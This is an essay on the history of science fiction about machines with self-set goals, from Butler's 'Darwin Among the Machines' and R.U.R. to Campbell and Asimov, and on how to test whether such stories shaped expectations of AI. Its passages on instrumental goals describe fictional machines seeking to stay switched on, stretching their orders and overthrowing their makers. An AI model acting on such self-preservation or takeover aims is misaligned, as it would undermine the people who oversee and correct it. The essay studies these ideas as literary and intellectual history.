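# Science fiction about machines with their own goals, and its influence on expectations of autonomous AI

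## What it means for a fictional machine to set its own agenda

Science fiction about machines with their own goals includes stories, novels, plays and films, dating back to the 1860s, in which a machine pursues an aim its makers did not choose. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, officials and journalists often mention these stories when they discuss what real AI systems might do. It is harder to establish whether the stories have shaped these people's expectations or only resemble them.

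Two nineteenth-century American stories show the basic contrast between a machine that kills because of its instructions and a machine that kills because it wants to. In Herman Melville's *The Bell-Tower* (1855), an Italian engineer named Bannadonna builds a clockwork figure to strike a great bell. Every hour the figure is meant to leave its sentry-box, slide along a groove, hit the bell at a fixed spot and return. Bannadonna winds it up to come out first at one o'clock, oils the groove, then touches up a sculpted face on the bell where the blow will land. He loses track of the time, and at one the figure comes out, strikes him on the head and kills him. Melville writes that the "blind slave obeyed its blinder lord; but, in obedience, slew him".

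In Ambrose Bierce's *Moxon's Master* (1899), an inventor named Moxon plays chess against an automaton he built. The automaton shrugs as if irritated and bangs the table. When Moxon calls checkmate, it shakes, then lunges across the board and strangles him, although he did not build it to kill. Earlier, Moxon tells the narrator that all matter is alive and that metal absorbs some of its maker's intelligence and purpose as he shapes it, which might explain how the automaton came to have a will of its own.

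Bierce left room for doubt about the killing. Just before the attack, the narrator hears a whirring that reminds him of a slipped ratchet, so the killing may have been a malfunction, and years later he is less sure of what he saw. Library of America's *From Ambrose Bierce* (2018) recounts how scholars in the 1980s and 1990s proposed a human killer, either a jealous mistress or Moxon's workman, though few readers have agreed.

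The reader has to infer from a machine's behavior whether it wants anything, and Moxon suggests how. He once set a stake near a climbing vine and moved it whenever the vine got close. Each time, the vine changed course and grew toward the stake again, until it abandoned the stake and went to a tree. On this view, behavior reveals a goal when the end stays fixed while the route to it changes.

A self-set goal is an aim a machine pursues that its makers or users did not choose for it. Bannadonna's figure has none, since he designed its stroke and it hit him only because his head was in the way. Moxon's automaton has one if the narrator is right. The definition does not require consciousness. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Automata* instead distinguishes robots, which think, from automata, which only play back prior instructions and "cannot originate". In most stories, the two definitions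 sort machines the same way. But Samuel Butler, the English author who began the tradition in 1863, imagined machines that would come to rule people without having any feelings.

### Five plots and one shortcut

Writers have supplied machines with unchosen aims, or with something very close to them, in five main ways.

- Evolution: machines acquire aims through variation, reproduction and selection, much as animals did. Butler proposed this in a newspaper letter, and Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, follow the idea from there into the twentieth century.
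- Revolt: machines that serve come to resent or reject their masters, like the factory-made workers of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920).
- Literal obedience: a machine does exactly what it was told and the result is not what anyone wanted. Melville's bell-striker is the plain case.
- Reinterpretation: a machine extends the meaning of its orders until they justify acts nobody ordered. In Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (1953), flying machines built to prevent murder count more and more things as murder.
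- Conflicting orders: a machine with incompatible instructions finds its own way to satisfy them. In Isaac Asimov's "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot that has to answer questions but must not hurt anyone tells people what they would like to hear.

Literal obedience is a borderline case, because the maker chose the aim and failed only to foresee where it led. But it is hard to exclude, since it is not always distinct from reinterpretation. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots ordered "to serve man, to obey, and to guard men from harm" end up tranquillising or lobotomising people to keep them happy. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robots* describes them as taking their mission too literally, but one could just as well say that they have stretched the word "harm" to include unhappiness. A rough test is whether the person who gave the order would have to admit that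 its words covered the act. Bannadonna would, because he set the figure to hit that spot at that hour. It is much less clear that someone who asked for protection from harm would have to admit that the request covered brain surgery.

A machine can also acquire a new goal because it helps with one it already has. This is called an instrumental goal. Staying switched on is the usual example, since a machine can do very little once someone has turned it off. In *R.U.R.*, the robots rise up because they despise their masters, but they cannot reproduce, and they will die out because the written formula for making more of them has been lost. They kill every human except one man, whom they spare on condition that he work to rediscover it. Their wish to continue as a race is enough to make them want the formula. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose final goal is exactly the one its owner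 gave it, so even a perfectly loyal machine could acquire goals that its owner never chose and would not like.

### Older stories

Artificial servants are far older than these plots. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus makes self-moving tripods that wait on the gods, and Aristotle thought such devices might replace slaves. Hero of Alexandria designed a mechanical theatre in the first century, and in the eighteenth Jacques de Vaucanson showed a mechanical duck that appeared to digest food. Wolfgang von Kempelen's chess-playing Turk, first shown in 1769, toured for decades with a human chess master hidden inside the cabinet. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, for at least a thousand years people seem not to have feared that real automata would change history. Many of these machines were court entertainments.

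The golem of Jewish tradition is an artificial man whom a sage brings to life through sacred knowledge. In the Talmudic passage reproduced in Sefaria's *The Golem*, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no reply, and tells him to return to his dust. The creature disobeys nobody in this episode. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, making a golem became a mystical ritual among Jewish pietists in Germany in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries.

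The story of the golem of Prague, who serves Rabbi Judah Loew and in many tellings runs amok, is a later addition to golem legend, and people still disagree about how late. Leiman, in *The Golem of Prague in Recent Rabbinic Literature*, discusses a dispute that began when a Brooklyn rabbi said that nobody had credited Loew with a golem before a 1909 book. It is therefore not safe to treat the Prague story as a medieval warning about technology, though people often do.

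The broom in Goethe's ballad "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797) obeys literally and has no will of its own. An apprentice enchants it to fetch water, forgets the word that stops it, and splits it with an axe, after which two brooms fetch water. The flood ends as soon as the master comes home and speaks the right word. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, later applied the ballad to computers.

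Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is the one story in this older stock whose creature plainly has aims of his own. He wants company. He begs his maker for a mate, a plea that Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over* sets beside the robots' need for the lost formula in *R.U.R.* When Victor Frankenstein goes back on his promise, the creature turns to revenge. He is no machine, however. Victor assembles him from dead bodies, and he learns to speak and read much as a child would. (Čapek's robots are organic too, but a factory turns them out as labour-saving equipment, and people soon used the word "robot" for mechanical servants of every kind.)

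### What would show that a story shaped an expectation

A resemblance between a present-day worry about AI and the work of Shelley, Butler or Čapek does not show that these writers influenced it. In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, the historian Quentin Skinner (1969) criticized similar reasoning in his own field, political thought. He objected to scholars who credit old writers with "anticipations" of doctrines those writers had never heard of, and who infer influence because a passage in one book reminds them of a passage in an earlier one.

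Skinner wanted a much stricter test, which required showing that the later writer knew the earlier work, could not have found the idea anywhere else, and could not have reached it alone. He admitted that the last condition is very hard to satisfy. He later called his early polemics ill-judged as well as abusive, and some historians of political thought have since returned to studying influence, but his three conditions are still a good list of the ways a claim of influence can be wrong.

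For science fiction, the second condition causes the most trouble, because writers and scientists read the same science. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge debating club a machine that could make others like itself, with natural selection acting on the offspring. Butler had published a similar idea four years earlier on the other side of the world, but Marshall had little need of Butler, since both men could read Darwin's book. Marshall's paper did not enter the scientific literature until 1994, so a 1930s robot story that resembles it was almost certainly not influenced by it. When George Eliot wrote about self-reproducing machines in 1879, Butler thought she had "cribbed" from him. Taylor and Dorin say the truth is more complicated, and Eliot's own narrator remarks that such ideas seem to be flying around in the air with other germs.

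Shared news, like shared science, can change both fiction and people's expectations of machines without one influencing the other. Writers treated robots with more suspicion after 1945, a change that the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction connects with the atom bomb. A physicist who became gloomy about machines in 1947 might have been influenced by a magazine story or by the bomb itself.

Evidence that a story influenced someone comes in four grades: resemblance, citation, personal testimony and measured effect.

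Resemblance is the weakest evidence that a story influenced a later idea, because it shows only that the idea was in print by the time the story appeared. Dates can rule out influence, since no one can take an expectation from a story that does not yet exist, but they cannot prove it, even when someone certainly encountered the supposed source. Charles Babbage played the Turk twice and lost both games, and Library of America notes that soon afterwards he published the first designs for his Difference Engine, an automatic calculating machine. The Turk is a plausible source for his later writing about machines that play games. But the Difference Engine was meant for arithmetic, and the order of events is almost the only evidence that the Turk influenced it.

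Documented influence is influence supported by a citation, letter, interview or other record, as well as by a likeness. A citation proves that the author knew the story, but not how much the story influenced the work. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), which covers research into human-computer interaction, includes both a paper whose technique was inspired by the folded space of Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* and a passing remark that KITT, the driverless car of an American television series, is no longer science fiction. A simple count would weigh the two equally. A missing citation does not prove much either, because researchers do not have to cite a film they saw as teenagers.

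Official and institutional records have a similar limit. In 1965 Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, heard that the Weizmann Institute in Israel had completed a new computer and suggested the name "Golem Aleph". The institute's Chaim Pekeris agreed on condition that Scholem come to the dedication and explain the name, according to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal's Robot*. Few links between a legend and a computer are better documented, but this one concerns only the computer's name, since the machine was already finished.

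Personal testimony is more direct evidence of how someone came to hold an idea. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his work, and without that statement the likeness between Butler's work and Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) would not establish influence. *What AI researchers read*, a pilot study, reports interviews with twenty AI researchers in Britain about their leisure reading and identifies six areas where literature plays a part, including career choice and ethical thinking. But people misremember, and some flatter themselves. Asimov said that he devised his Three Laws of Robotics (do not harm humans, obey them, protect yourself, in that order of priority) to counter a fear of robots that he called the "Frankenstein complex", but the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction finds little sign of that fear in the robot stories that magazines were printing when he started.

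People's accounts of how science fiction influences others are also much weaker evidence than their accounts of how it influenced them. The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger interviewed scientists and policymakers and concluded in 2010 that they use science fiction as an alibi, because they can blame it for public fears about a technology and then dismiss those fears without arguing about them. Pintér (2026) describes this criticism in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of the English-language research, and adds that nobody knows exactly how science fiction affects lay people's opinions, or even whether they accept what they see in it.

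Measured effect is the only grade that tests this directly. A survey can compare the expectations of people who watch a lot of science fiction with those of people who watch little, but the two groups may have differed before they saw any. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to see a film or not. Pintér concludes from work published up to 2025 that science fiction does give lay people a frame of reference, but that its effect is not linear and depends heavily on context. Experiments are less informative than their rigour suggests, because watching one film for an hour is very different from watching films over a lifetime. No experiment can show how the founders of computing and AI would have thought without the robot magazines of the 1940s, so the evidence about them has to come from what they wrote and what they later said.

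## Evolving machines and rebellious workers, 1863 to 1921

Samuel Butler went to New Zealand in 1859 to farm sheep, and read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* there soon after it was published. In December 1862 he defended the book in an anonymous dialogue in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. A copy reached Darwin, who did not know the author and tried to get an English magazine to reprint it, according to the editor's notes in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). On 13 June 1863 *The Press* printed Butler's letter about machines, signed "Cellarius".

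The comparison between machines and species was already in print by then. In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray, explaining natural selection to readers of *The Atlantic*, asked them to suppose that boats could breed. Builders would vary the design, the best boats would leave descendants, and one primordial boat would give rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, describes this as perhaps the first published comparison of its kind. Gray used the comparison to explain living things, whereas Butler asked what machines themselves would become.

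### Butler's argument for destroying the machines

Butler, in *Darwin Among the Machines*, argued in roughly seven steps.

1. Machines develop much faster than plants and animals. The simple lever has already led to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship.
2. Usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things. Machines even have vestigial organs, such as the little knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once a broad base that kept the heat off the table.
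3. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves and to act by themselves. This power will do for machines what intellect has done for humans.
4. Machines will therefore become the superior race, and people will be to them what horses and dogs are to people.
5. The machines will treat people kindly, because they need people to feed them, mend them and build their offspring.
6. People meanwhile spend more and more of their lives tending machines, so the machines' supremacy is only a matter of time.
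7. People should therefore destroy every machine at once. If they cannot, that proves they are slaves already.

The last step in Butler's argument is unfair because he counts any refusal to smash steam engines as bondage, even though people might refuse simply because they like having them.

The letter is also an odd beginning for a tradition about machines with their own goals, because Butler's machines hardly have any. He credits them with "a spirit that knows no wants". In his version of the evolution plot, machines end up in charge without trying to, because people, each for their own reasons, keep improving them.

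Butler came closer to giving machines aims in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveller who finds a country whose people have destroyed their more advanced machines. Three chapters present a treatise on the danger, which the traveller translates. In the first, *The Book of the Machines*, the treatise argues that the Earth was once a hot ball on which no observer would have expected minds to appear, yet they did, so machines that have little consciousness now could have more later. It adds that either much of what people call mechanical action already involves some consciousness, in which case the more advanced machines have the beginnings of it, or humans descend from things that had none, in which case conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones.

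His main example is a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots along the floor, up the wall and out of the window toward the light. He concludes that it "knows perfectly well what he wants and how to get it". If someone objects that the potato's behavior is only chemistry, he asks whether human feelings are anything else. Bierce's Moxon applied the same test to a climbing vine in 1899. Bierce may have read *Erewhon*, but the similarity alone doesn't show that he did. If wanting something only requires pursuing it steadily, a machine could come to want things without being more conscious than a potato.

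The treatise finds nothing to fear in any existing machine, but it warns about the speed at which machines are changing. It proposes destroying the most advanced ones, though it admits they are harmless, because people can still stop the process now and may not be able to later. It also expects machines to communicate without people one day. When one train whistles and another backs away, the warning still has to pass through a driver's ears, but the treatise predicts that machines will eventually do their own hearing. Some people think human moral influence will be enough to rule the machines, but the treatise doubts that it will ever be safe to rely on a machine's moral sense.

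In the 1863 letter Butler had left the reproduction of machines to people and joked about a "fertile union between two steam engines". *Babbage Meets Darwin* sets out the better answer that the treatise's author gives. He argues that a machine can reproduce with help, as a flower does when a bee pollinates it. Machines have helped to make nearly every other machine, so machines as a group already reproduce, with people in the role of the bee. People help willingly because better machines make them richer. The machines, in his phrase, have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". He also expects people to grow weaker, because machines make the strong and the weak equally capable and so remove the selection that kept human bodies fit.

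### Machines as limbs, and whether Butler was joking

Seven years before *Erewhon*, Butler had argued nearly the opposite, that machines are extra limbs. In "Lucubratio Ebria", which he sent to *The Press* from London in 1865 and which *Canterbury Pieces* reprints, he criticizes an earlier letter to the paper, also his own, for treating machines as animals and expecting them to triumph. He says an ape that learned to carry a stick became the first creature to add to its own body, and humans have gone on adding to theirs ever since. He calls an umbrella an organ for keeping off the rain, and a railway train a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

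On this view a machine cannot have goals of its own, any more than a foot can. The important differences are between people, and Butler says that a rich man, who can attach a steamship to himself whenever he wants to travel, is more highly organised than a poor man who cannot. He calls the Rothschilds the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. He admits that some of this is open to question, and says at the start that he wrote under the influence of hot whisky and water. He never settled on one of the two views. In his 1901 preface to *Erewhon* he recalled that the idea of machines as limbs had led him to a theory of heredity he still believed, and that he had also worked a version of it into the novel.

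Several reviewers of *Erewhon* thought that Butler was making fun of Darwin by applying natural selection to steam engines. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872, about six weeks after the novel was published. He called the machine theory "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun", then put it in the novel to show how easily a clever writer can make an absurd proposition plausible by departing from strict scientific method. His target was "Butler's analogy", which the editors of Darwin's letters identify as Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736). That book argued from the order of nature for the divine government described in the Bible. Butler repeated his denial in the preface to the second edition but only hinted at the target. He later told Darwin that this edition had made clear he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

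Butler admired Darwin and had an obvious motive for soothing him, but the denial fits the dialogue of 1862, and Butler gave the same account in public a month later. However, he rewrote the argument repeatedly over nearly ten years, which makes it harder to believe that the whole thing was a joke. According to *darwin among the machines*, a web page about the letter, the critic Lewis Mumford thought that only the call to destroy all machines was unserious. *Babbage Meets Darwin* goes further, taking the treatise in *Erewhon* as representative of Butler's own thinking because it grew out of his earlier articles. That reading is hard to reconcile with what he told Darwin.

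Butler probably found the argument fascinating but did not believe its conclusion, and he certainly did not offer it as a forecast. His own view matters less for his influence, since readers could take the argument seriously even if he did not. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both cited him on machines in the mid-twentieth century.

### Marshall's learning machine and Eliot's unconscious successors

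Unlike any of Butler's versions, Alfred Marshall's debating-club paper "Ye Machine" (c. 1867) explains how a machine would come to have an aim. Marshall was trying to find out how much of the mind a purely mechanical account could cover, and *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes enough of his design to show how it works.

Marshall's machine has sensors, moving parts and many wheels. Whenever two wheels turn together, the machine joins them with a loose band. If one of them turns again, the band tends to pull the other round, though it slips if something resists. Each repetition tightens the band. Suppose one wheel turns when fuel runs low and another when the machine moves toward a coal heap. After enough repetitions, low fuel alone will start the machine toward the coal. This is associative learning. Marshall adds that good or bad results could strengthen or weaken an action, so that the machine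 would acquire instincts for keeping itself in certain states.

Marshall then lets natural selection act on the machine's offspring. Those that find fuel most easily run longest, so the instincts that help a machine keep going accumulate over generations. A second set of wheels, which Marshall calls the Cerebrum, lets the machine run through sequences of future events before acting. He says a very powerful machine of this kind might discover natural laws that humans have not, and might "set to work to dig for its own coal", an instrumental goal that nobody has to give it.

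Marshall was not worried by this. He thought natural selection might also give such machines the ability to cooperate, strong powers of sympathy and a moral character, though Butler's Erewhonian would not have trusted any of these machines. Neither man gives much reason for his view of machine morality, and selection for finding fuel could presumably favor cooperation in some surroundings and theft in others.

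The machines that replace humanity in George Eliot's 1879 chapter *Shadows Of The Coming Race* have no feelings. In the chapter, a gloomy narrator argues with his cheerful friend Trost. The narrator has been watching a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and throws out the light ones, and he wonders whether such machines will supersede people. Trost replies that machines are extensions of the human body and depend on people to build and feed them, so "When we cease, they cease." Butler had argued much the same in 1865.

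The narrator answers that this dependence is temporary because, by Trost's own account, better machines need less tending. At some point a machine may find its own materials, repair itself and reproduce by splitting or budding, "either by man's contrivance or as an unforeseen result". Natural selection will then drive humans out. Most people will already have become weak and stupid because they have so little to do, and the clever few will wear out their nerves trying to keep up with the machines.

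Butler's machines of 1863 keep people as well-treated livestock because they need human help to reproduce, whereas Eliot's machines reproduce without it and people die out. The outcome depends on whether machines will always need that help, and neither writer could do much more than guess.

Eliot's narrator treats consciousness as an "idle parasite", a noise that accompanies actions without causing them. He imagines a parliament of machines in which one honourable instrument discharges a powerful current at another, "entirely without animosity". These machines have goals of their own, since they find their own supplies and maintain themselves after everyone who might have wanted them to is dead. But they do not rebel, and no one could bargain with them or appeal to their sympathy. At the end the narrator disowns the idea, telling Trost that nobody really holds such views.

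Butler's complaint that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon* looks weaker given his own experience. When *Erewhon* first appeared, anonymously, many readers took it for a sequel to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's *The Coming Race* (1871), the novel Eliot's title refers to. *Babbage Meets Darwin* reports that sales fell by 90 per cent once readers learned who had written it. In his second preface to *Erewhon*, Butler explained that he had finished nearly all of it before he saw an advertisement for *The Coming Race*, and that the many small similarities surprised him. He expected readers to accept coincidence in his own case, and Eliot had at least as good a claim to it, since she knew Darwin and had read the *Origin* within days of its publication.

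### Bierce's automaton and Forster's Machine

Bierce's *Moxon's Master*, a later story, is harder to classify. Many scholars, including the critic S. T. Joshi, credit it with starting the tradition of stories about dangerous artificial intelligence, according to Library of America's *Ambrose Bierce (1842–1914?)*. Unlike in the evolution stories, the danger comes from the temper of a single machine in a single room.

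If the narrator saw what he thinks he saw, the automaton wanted to kill Moxon. It is not clear that it had a goal in the stronger sense that Moxon suggests with his vine, because its first lunge succeeds and nobody sees whether it would have tried another way. Killing its opponent also doesn't help it win at chess, the task it was evidently made for. The murder looks like an outburst rather than a plan, so the story is an early example of revolt, or at least of resentment, but a poor example of a machine pursuing an agenda.

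The Machine in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is far more powerful than Moxon's automaton but has much less will of its own. People live underground in separate rooms, where the worldwide Machine supplies everything their bodies need. They have time for ideas and have become physically feeble. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, which continues the history in *Babbage Meets Darwin* into the twentieth century, highlights the "mending apparatus" that repairs the Machine. Eventually this apparatus breaks down, nothing can repair it, and civilization collapses.

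Self-repair is the closest thing the Machine has to an aim, but that is simply the function of its mending apparatus. Forster mentions only in passing that the Machine has evolved new tubes and even nerve-centres. When the apparatus fails, the Machine does not look for another way to survive, as Marshall's coal-digging machine might have. Forster kept Butler's idea that people who depend on machines grow weak, but largely left out the idea that the machines would then rule them. His people die because the Machine stops working, which is nearly the opposite of a machine pursuing its own plans.

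### How the robots of *R.U.R.* come to revolt

Karel Čapek published the play *R.U.R.* in 1920, and it was first performed in 1921. The initials stand for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that makes robots on a remote island. The name Rossum comes from the Czech word for reason. By the time the play opened in London in 1923, it had been translated into thirty languages, according to *Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), a lecture by the historian of science Jim Endersby.

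Karel Čapek's brother Josef, a painter, suggested the word "robot". Karel had first thought of calling his artificial workers "Labors", from the English word, but he was not satisfied and asked Josef for advice, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Robot the Most Famous Czech Celebrates 100 Years*. Linda Hall Library notes that Karel corrected people who gave him the credit. The word comes from *robota*, which means forced labour or drudgery, in particular the labour that serfs owed in the Habsburg lands in the early nineteenth century.

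At the beginning of the play, the robots want nothing. Helena Glory, who represents a group that hopes to liberate them, discovers that they have no interest in freedom and would have nothing to spend wages on. They lack even an instinct for self-preservation, so they damage themselves, which costs the company money. Dr Gall, the head of the experimental department, is therefore working on nerves that will let them feel pain. Helena asks why he does not give them souls too, and he says that would raise the price, which has fallen from $10,000 to $150 a robot in fifteen years.

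Changes of this kind lead to the revolt. Giving some robots more human feelings, such as pain and irritability, also makes them capable of despising the people they work for, and they rise up. The company could stop making robots when the trouble begins, but its shareholders will not accept a cut in production, and governments and manufacturers keep ordering more. Meanwhile, people stop having children. The lost formula becomes urgent only after the robots have surrounded the factory.

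Čapek's robots have to acquire feelings before they care about surviving, unlike Marshall's machine, which gets its instinct to keep going from selection and needs no feelings for it. The robots' makers give them the capacity for pain to protect the company's property, and as a side effect the robots become resentful.

However, even robots that supposedly feel nothing occasionally stop work and grind their teeth, a condition the staff call Robot's Cramp. The company sends these robots to the stamping mill for recycling. The managers regard the condition as a fault, but it might equally be an early sign of rebellion. If so, Gall's changes only strengthened something that was already there.

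*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* connects the robots' dependence on a shared factory with Butler's idea that machines reproduce as a group. This similarity does not establish that Čapek took his idea from *Erewhon*.

### Čapek's objections

In June 1935, after reading that a Moscow film studio had made a picture in which mechanical robots trample the world, Čapek protested in a newspaper column, *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*. He insisted that his robots had no sheet metal or cogwheels in them. He had been thinking of modern chemistry, with its enzymes, hormones and vitamins, and had imagined a new substance that behaved like living matter and from which a different kind of life might have evolved. He refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that life, love or rebellion could arise in their cogwheels. He considered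 such a belief either an "unforgivable overvaluation of mechanics" or an insult to life.

Čapek could consistently fear what people would do with their inventions and still think it ridiculous that a steel machine might rebel, so he need not have changed his mind. After the play opened, he had told the London *Saturday Review*, "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* places the remark in the context of his horror at the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War. The remark sounds like a warning about technology, but it doesn't imply that machines could have their own goals, since a poison gas can escape human control without wanting anything.

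Čapek ends the column, however, by conceding defeat. He had written the play against his age's superstitious faith in machines, but people had replaced his chemical robots with metal ones because, he thought, they believed in machines more than in life. *R.U.R.* may well have led people to expect mechanical rebels, although Čapek thought that expectation was nonsense.

### Slaves, workers and forecasts

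*R.U.R.* can also be read as a play about human labour. Endersby starts his history of the robot in the 1830s with the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that mill owners installed to break strikes. The chemist Andrew Ure, who admired it, called it the "Iron Man" and predicted that such machines would make rebellious workers docile. Karl Marx hated what Ure hoped for but agreed with him about the machine's power. Endersby argues that their dispute shaped later pictures of the robot as a worker that never tires or asks for anything, which some people see as ideal and others as a degraded slave.

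Much in the play supports this. Its word for the machines, "robot", comes from serfdom. The manager, Domin, says that he wanted to turn all of mankind into an aristocracy living off "milliards of mechanical slaves". Many reviewers, writing soon after the Russian Revolution, took the play as an attack on Bolshevism, though it is at least as critical of the shareholders. Factory managers of the period were also trying to make people more like machines. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor, whose *Principles of Scientific Management* came out in 1911, timed workers' movements and set them a fixed pace. Čapek's 1935 account of the play discusses chemistry, life and the soul but not labour, though a later explanation need not cover everything in the play.

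If this reading is right, *R.U.R.* is weak evidence about what machines will do. Its robots revolt because they stand for people, and audiences already knew that enslaved or exploited people sometimes rise up. The resentment serfs felt about their work is not evidence that a real machine would resent its own. The play could also wrongly suggest that a machine without feelings is safe, whereas Marshall's machine would go after its coal without resenting anybody.

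Part of the plot of *R.U.R.* does not depend on the comparison with slavery. A company alters its product for a sensible commercial reason, the alteration has effects that nobody planned, and the company keeps selling because its customers and shareholders insist. Each of these things could also be true of a machine that had never felt pain, so a story about workers can still contain a sound argument about machines. But the reasons for believing that argument would have to come from engineering and economics, since Čapek could make the experiment turn out however he liked.

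The labour reading fits Butler and Eliot less well, because none of their machines resents its position and so there is no slave revolt to explain. Both writers do use the language of slavery. Eliot's Trost calls machines "the slaves of our race", while Butler describes people "bound down as slaves" to tend their engines. But their argument depends chiefly on the claims that people will go on improving machines because it is profitable, and that machines will need less and less human help to maintain and reproduce themselves. Whether those claims are true has little to do with how mill owners treated spinners, and does not depend on whether Butler was joking.

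## Robots and thinking machines in magazine fiction, 1926 to 1958

In the 1920s, American pulp magazines, cheap monthlies printed on rough paper, brought the idea that machines would one day manage without people to a wider audience. *Amazing Stories*, the first of them devoted entirely to science fiction, began in 1926. For about fifteen years, pulp writers mostly explained a machine's aims by having machines outgrow their builders. Around 1940, Isaac Asimov and a few others began to trace those aims to the orders and rules that people give their machines.

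### Machines that outgrow their makers

In Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), a scientist makes the mistake of building an artificial brain without knowing what it will want. The brain becomes conscious, builds enormous metal bodies and sends them out to attack people. The story repeats the revolt plot of *R.U.R.*, except that Hamilton's brain builds its own army, while Čapek's robots need the factory and the lost formula to make more of their kind.

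In "Automata" (1929), which uses the evolution plot, the British writer S. Fowler Wright imagines technology continuing to accelerate until machines no longer need people to service them. The machines reproduce, then learn to design their own offspring, and humanity dies out. People decide which machines to build next in Butler's letter, and natural selection determines this in Marshall's paper, but Wright's machines decide for themselves.

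No particular person makes a mistake in Wright's "Automata". *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* quotes his picture of early twentieth-century people standing "in silent adoration" around machines that made newspapers and needles. He thinks they could no more have foreseen the outcome than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter could have foreseen a cathedral. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* also notes his suggestion that only a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery would have prevented it.

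John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) also ends with only machines left in the solar system, though they do their best to prevent this. In the year 2538, two million people live at leisure among machines that think for themselves and enjoy helping. Then aliens arrive with a beam that kills every living thing but does not harm machines. Nearly all the machines work together for a day to build a new brain, F-1, and load it with everything that people and machines have learned. F-1 takes up a human scientist's half-formed idea about hydrogen and builds a better machine, F-2, burning out its own generators in the process. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing and dissolves it.

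F-2 finds a shield against the beam too late to protect more than two people, and the aliens kill everyone else. One of the survivors, the scientist Roal, consoles himself by thinking that man was always a parasite and that machines are the next stage of evolution.

F-2 then makes a small globe of pure energy and tries to read its thoughts, but fails. The globe tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient, adds "I can exist quite alone", and attacks. F-2 destroys the globe with a beam from the huge power plant that made it. A second globe is friendly and frightens the aliens away without killing any.

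Campbell never explains why one globe is hostile and the next is not. In his version of the evolution plot, each machine inherits its maker's loyalty until one turns out hostile. F-2 mistakenly creates something whose mind it cannot inspect, and survives only because it has a stronger weapon at hand.

The story now appears in histories of AI risk. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline posted on the web forum Less Wrong, cites it beside *Erewhon* under the heading of machine intelligence as an existential risk to humanity. The hostile globe partly supports this classification. But in the story, aliens kill the people and the machines fight to save them, so someone who knew it only from the timeline would expect nearly the opposite plot.

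Campbell was less cheerful about helpful machines three years later. In "The Machine" (1935), published as Don A. Stuart, a humanlike race builds a thinking machine and sets it to make better versions of itself. The final version supplies everything the race needs. Its users become stupid and uncivil, can no longer look after themselves, and start to worship it. The machine concludes that its presence is bad for them and leaves the planet.

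This machine gains its abilities through repeated redesign, but its departure is a case of reinterpretation, because it puts its users' welfare above what they asked for. Its makers did not foresee that people lose abilities they never use, although Butler and Forster had both warned of it. The ending also depends on the machine happening to count independence as part of its users' good, since one that counted only their comfort would have stayed.

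### Asimov's objection to the menacing robot

Asimov began writing robot stories when he was about twenty. He later explained that he had soon tired of the one stock robot plot in 1920s magazines, which writers took from Frankenstein and Rossum. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993), a two-part article for computer professionals, quotes his summary of the plot, in which robots "were created and destroyed their creator". Asimov agreed that knowledge has its dangers but did not think people should respond by retreating from it. His own robots would be "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers".

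His complaint fits Hamilton well enough and Wright loosely, but it fits the magazines of the 1930s less well. Campbell had written about loyal machines eight years before Asimov started. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), three robots visit Earth to find out where their ancestors came from and learn, to their surprise, that people made them. In Joseph E. Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), the last robots on a ruined Earth try to build more of their kind, fail, and corrode.

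Asimov also had a direct model for a sympathetic robot. In Eando Binder's "I, Robot" (1939), people blame a robot named Adam Link for the accidental death of his maker and hunt him with guns. He fights back at first, but after reading *Frankenstein* he understands why they fear him and prepares to destroy himself. According to the historian Roslynn Haynes, in an account reprinted by Literary Hub, Asimov acknowledged that the story caught his attention and that he began "Robbie", his first robot story, two months after reading it. This is evidence of Binder's influence, but it also weakens Asimov's claim to have broken with the stock plot, since Binder had already done so.

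Asimov worked out the Three Laws of Robotics in 1940 with Campbell, then the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*. The magazine published every story in Asimov's collection *I, Robot* (1950) except "Robbie", according to the library reference service EBSCO. The First Law forbids a robot to harm people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey people and the Third to protect itself, but each gives way to the Laws before it.

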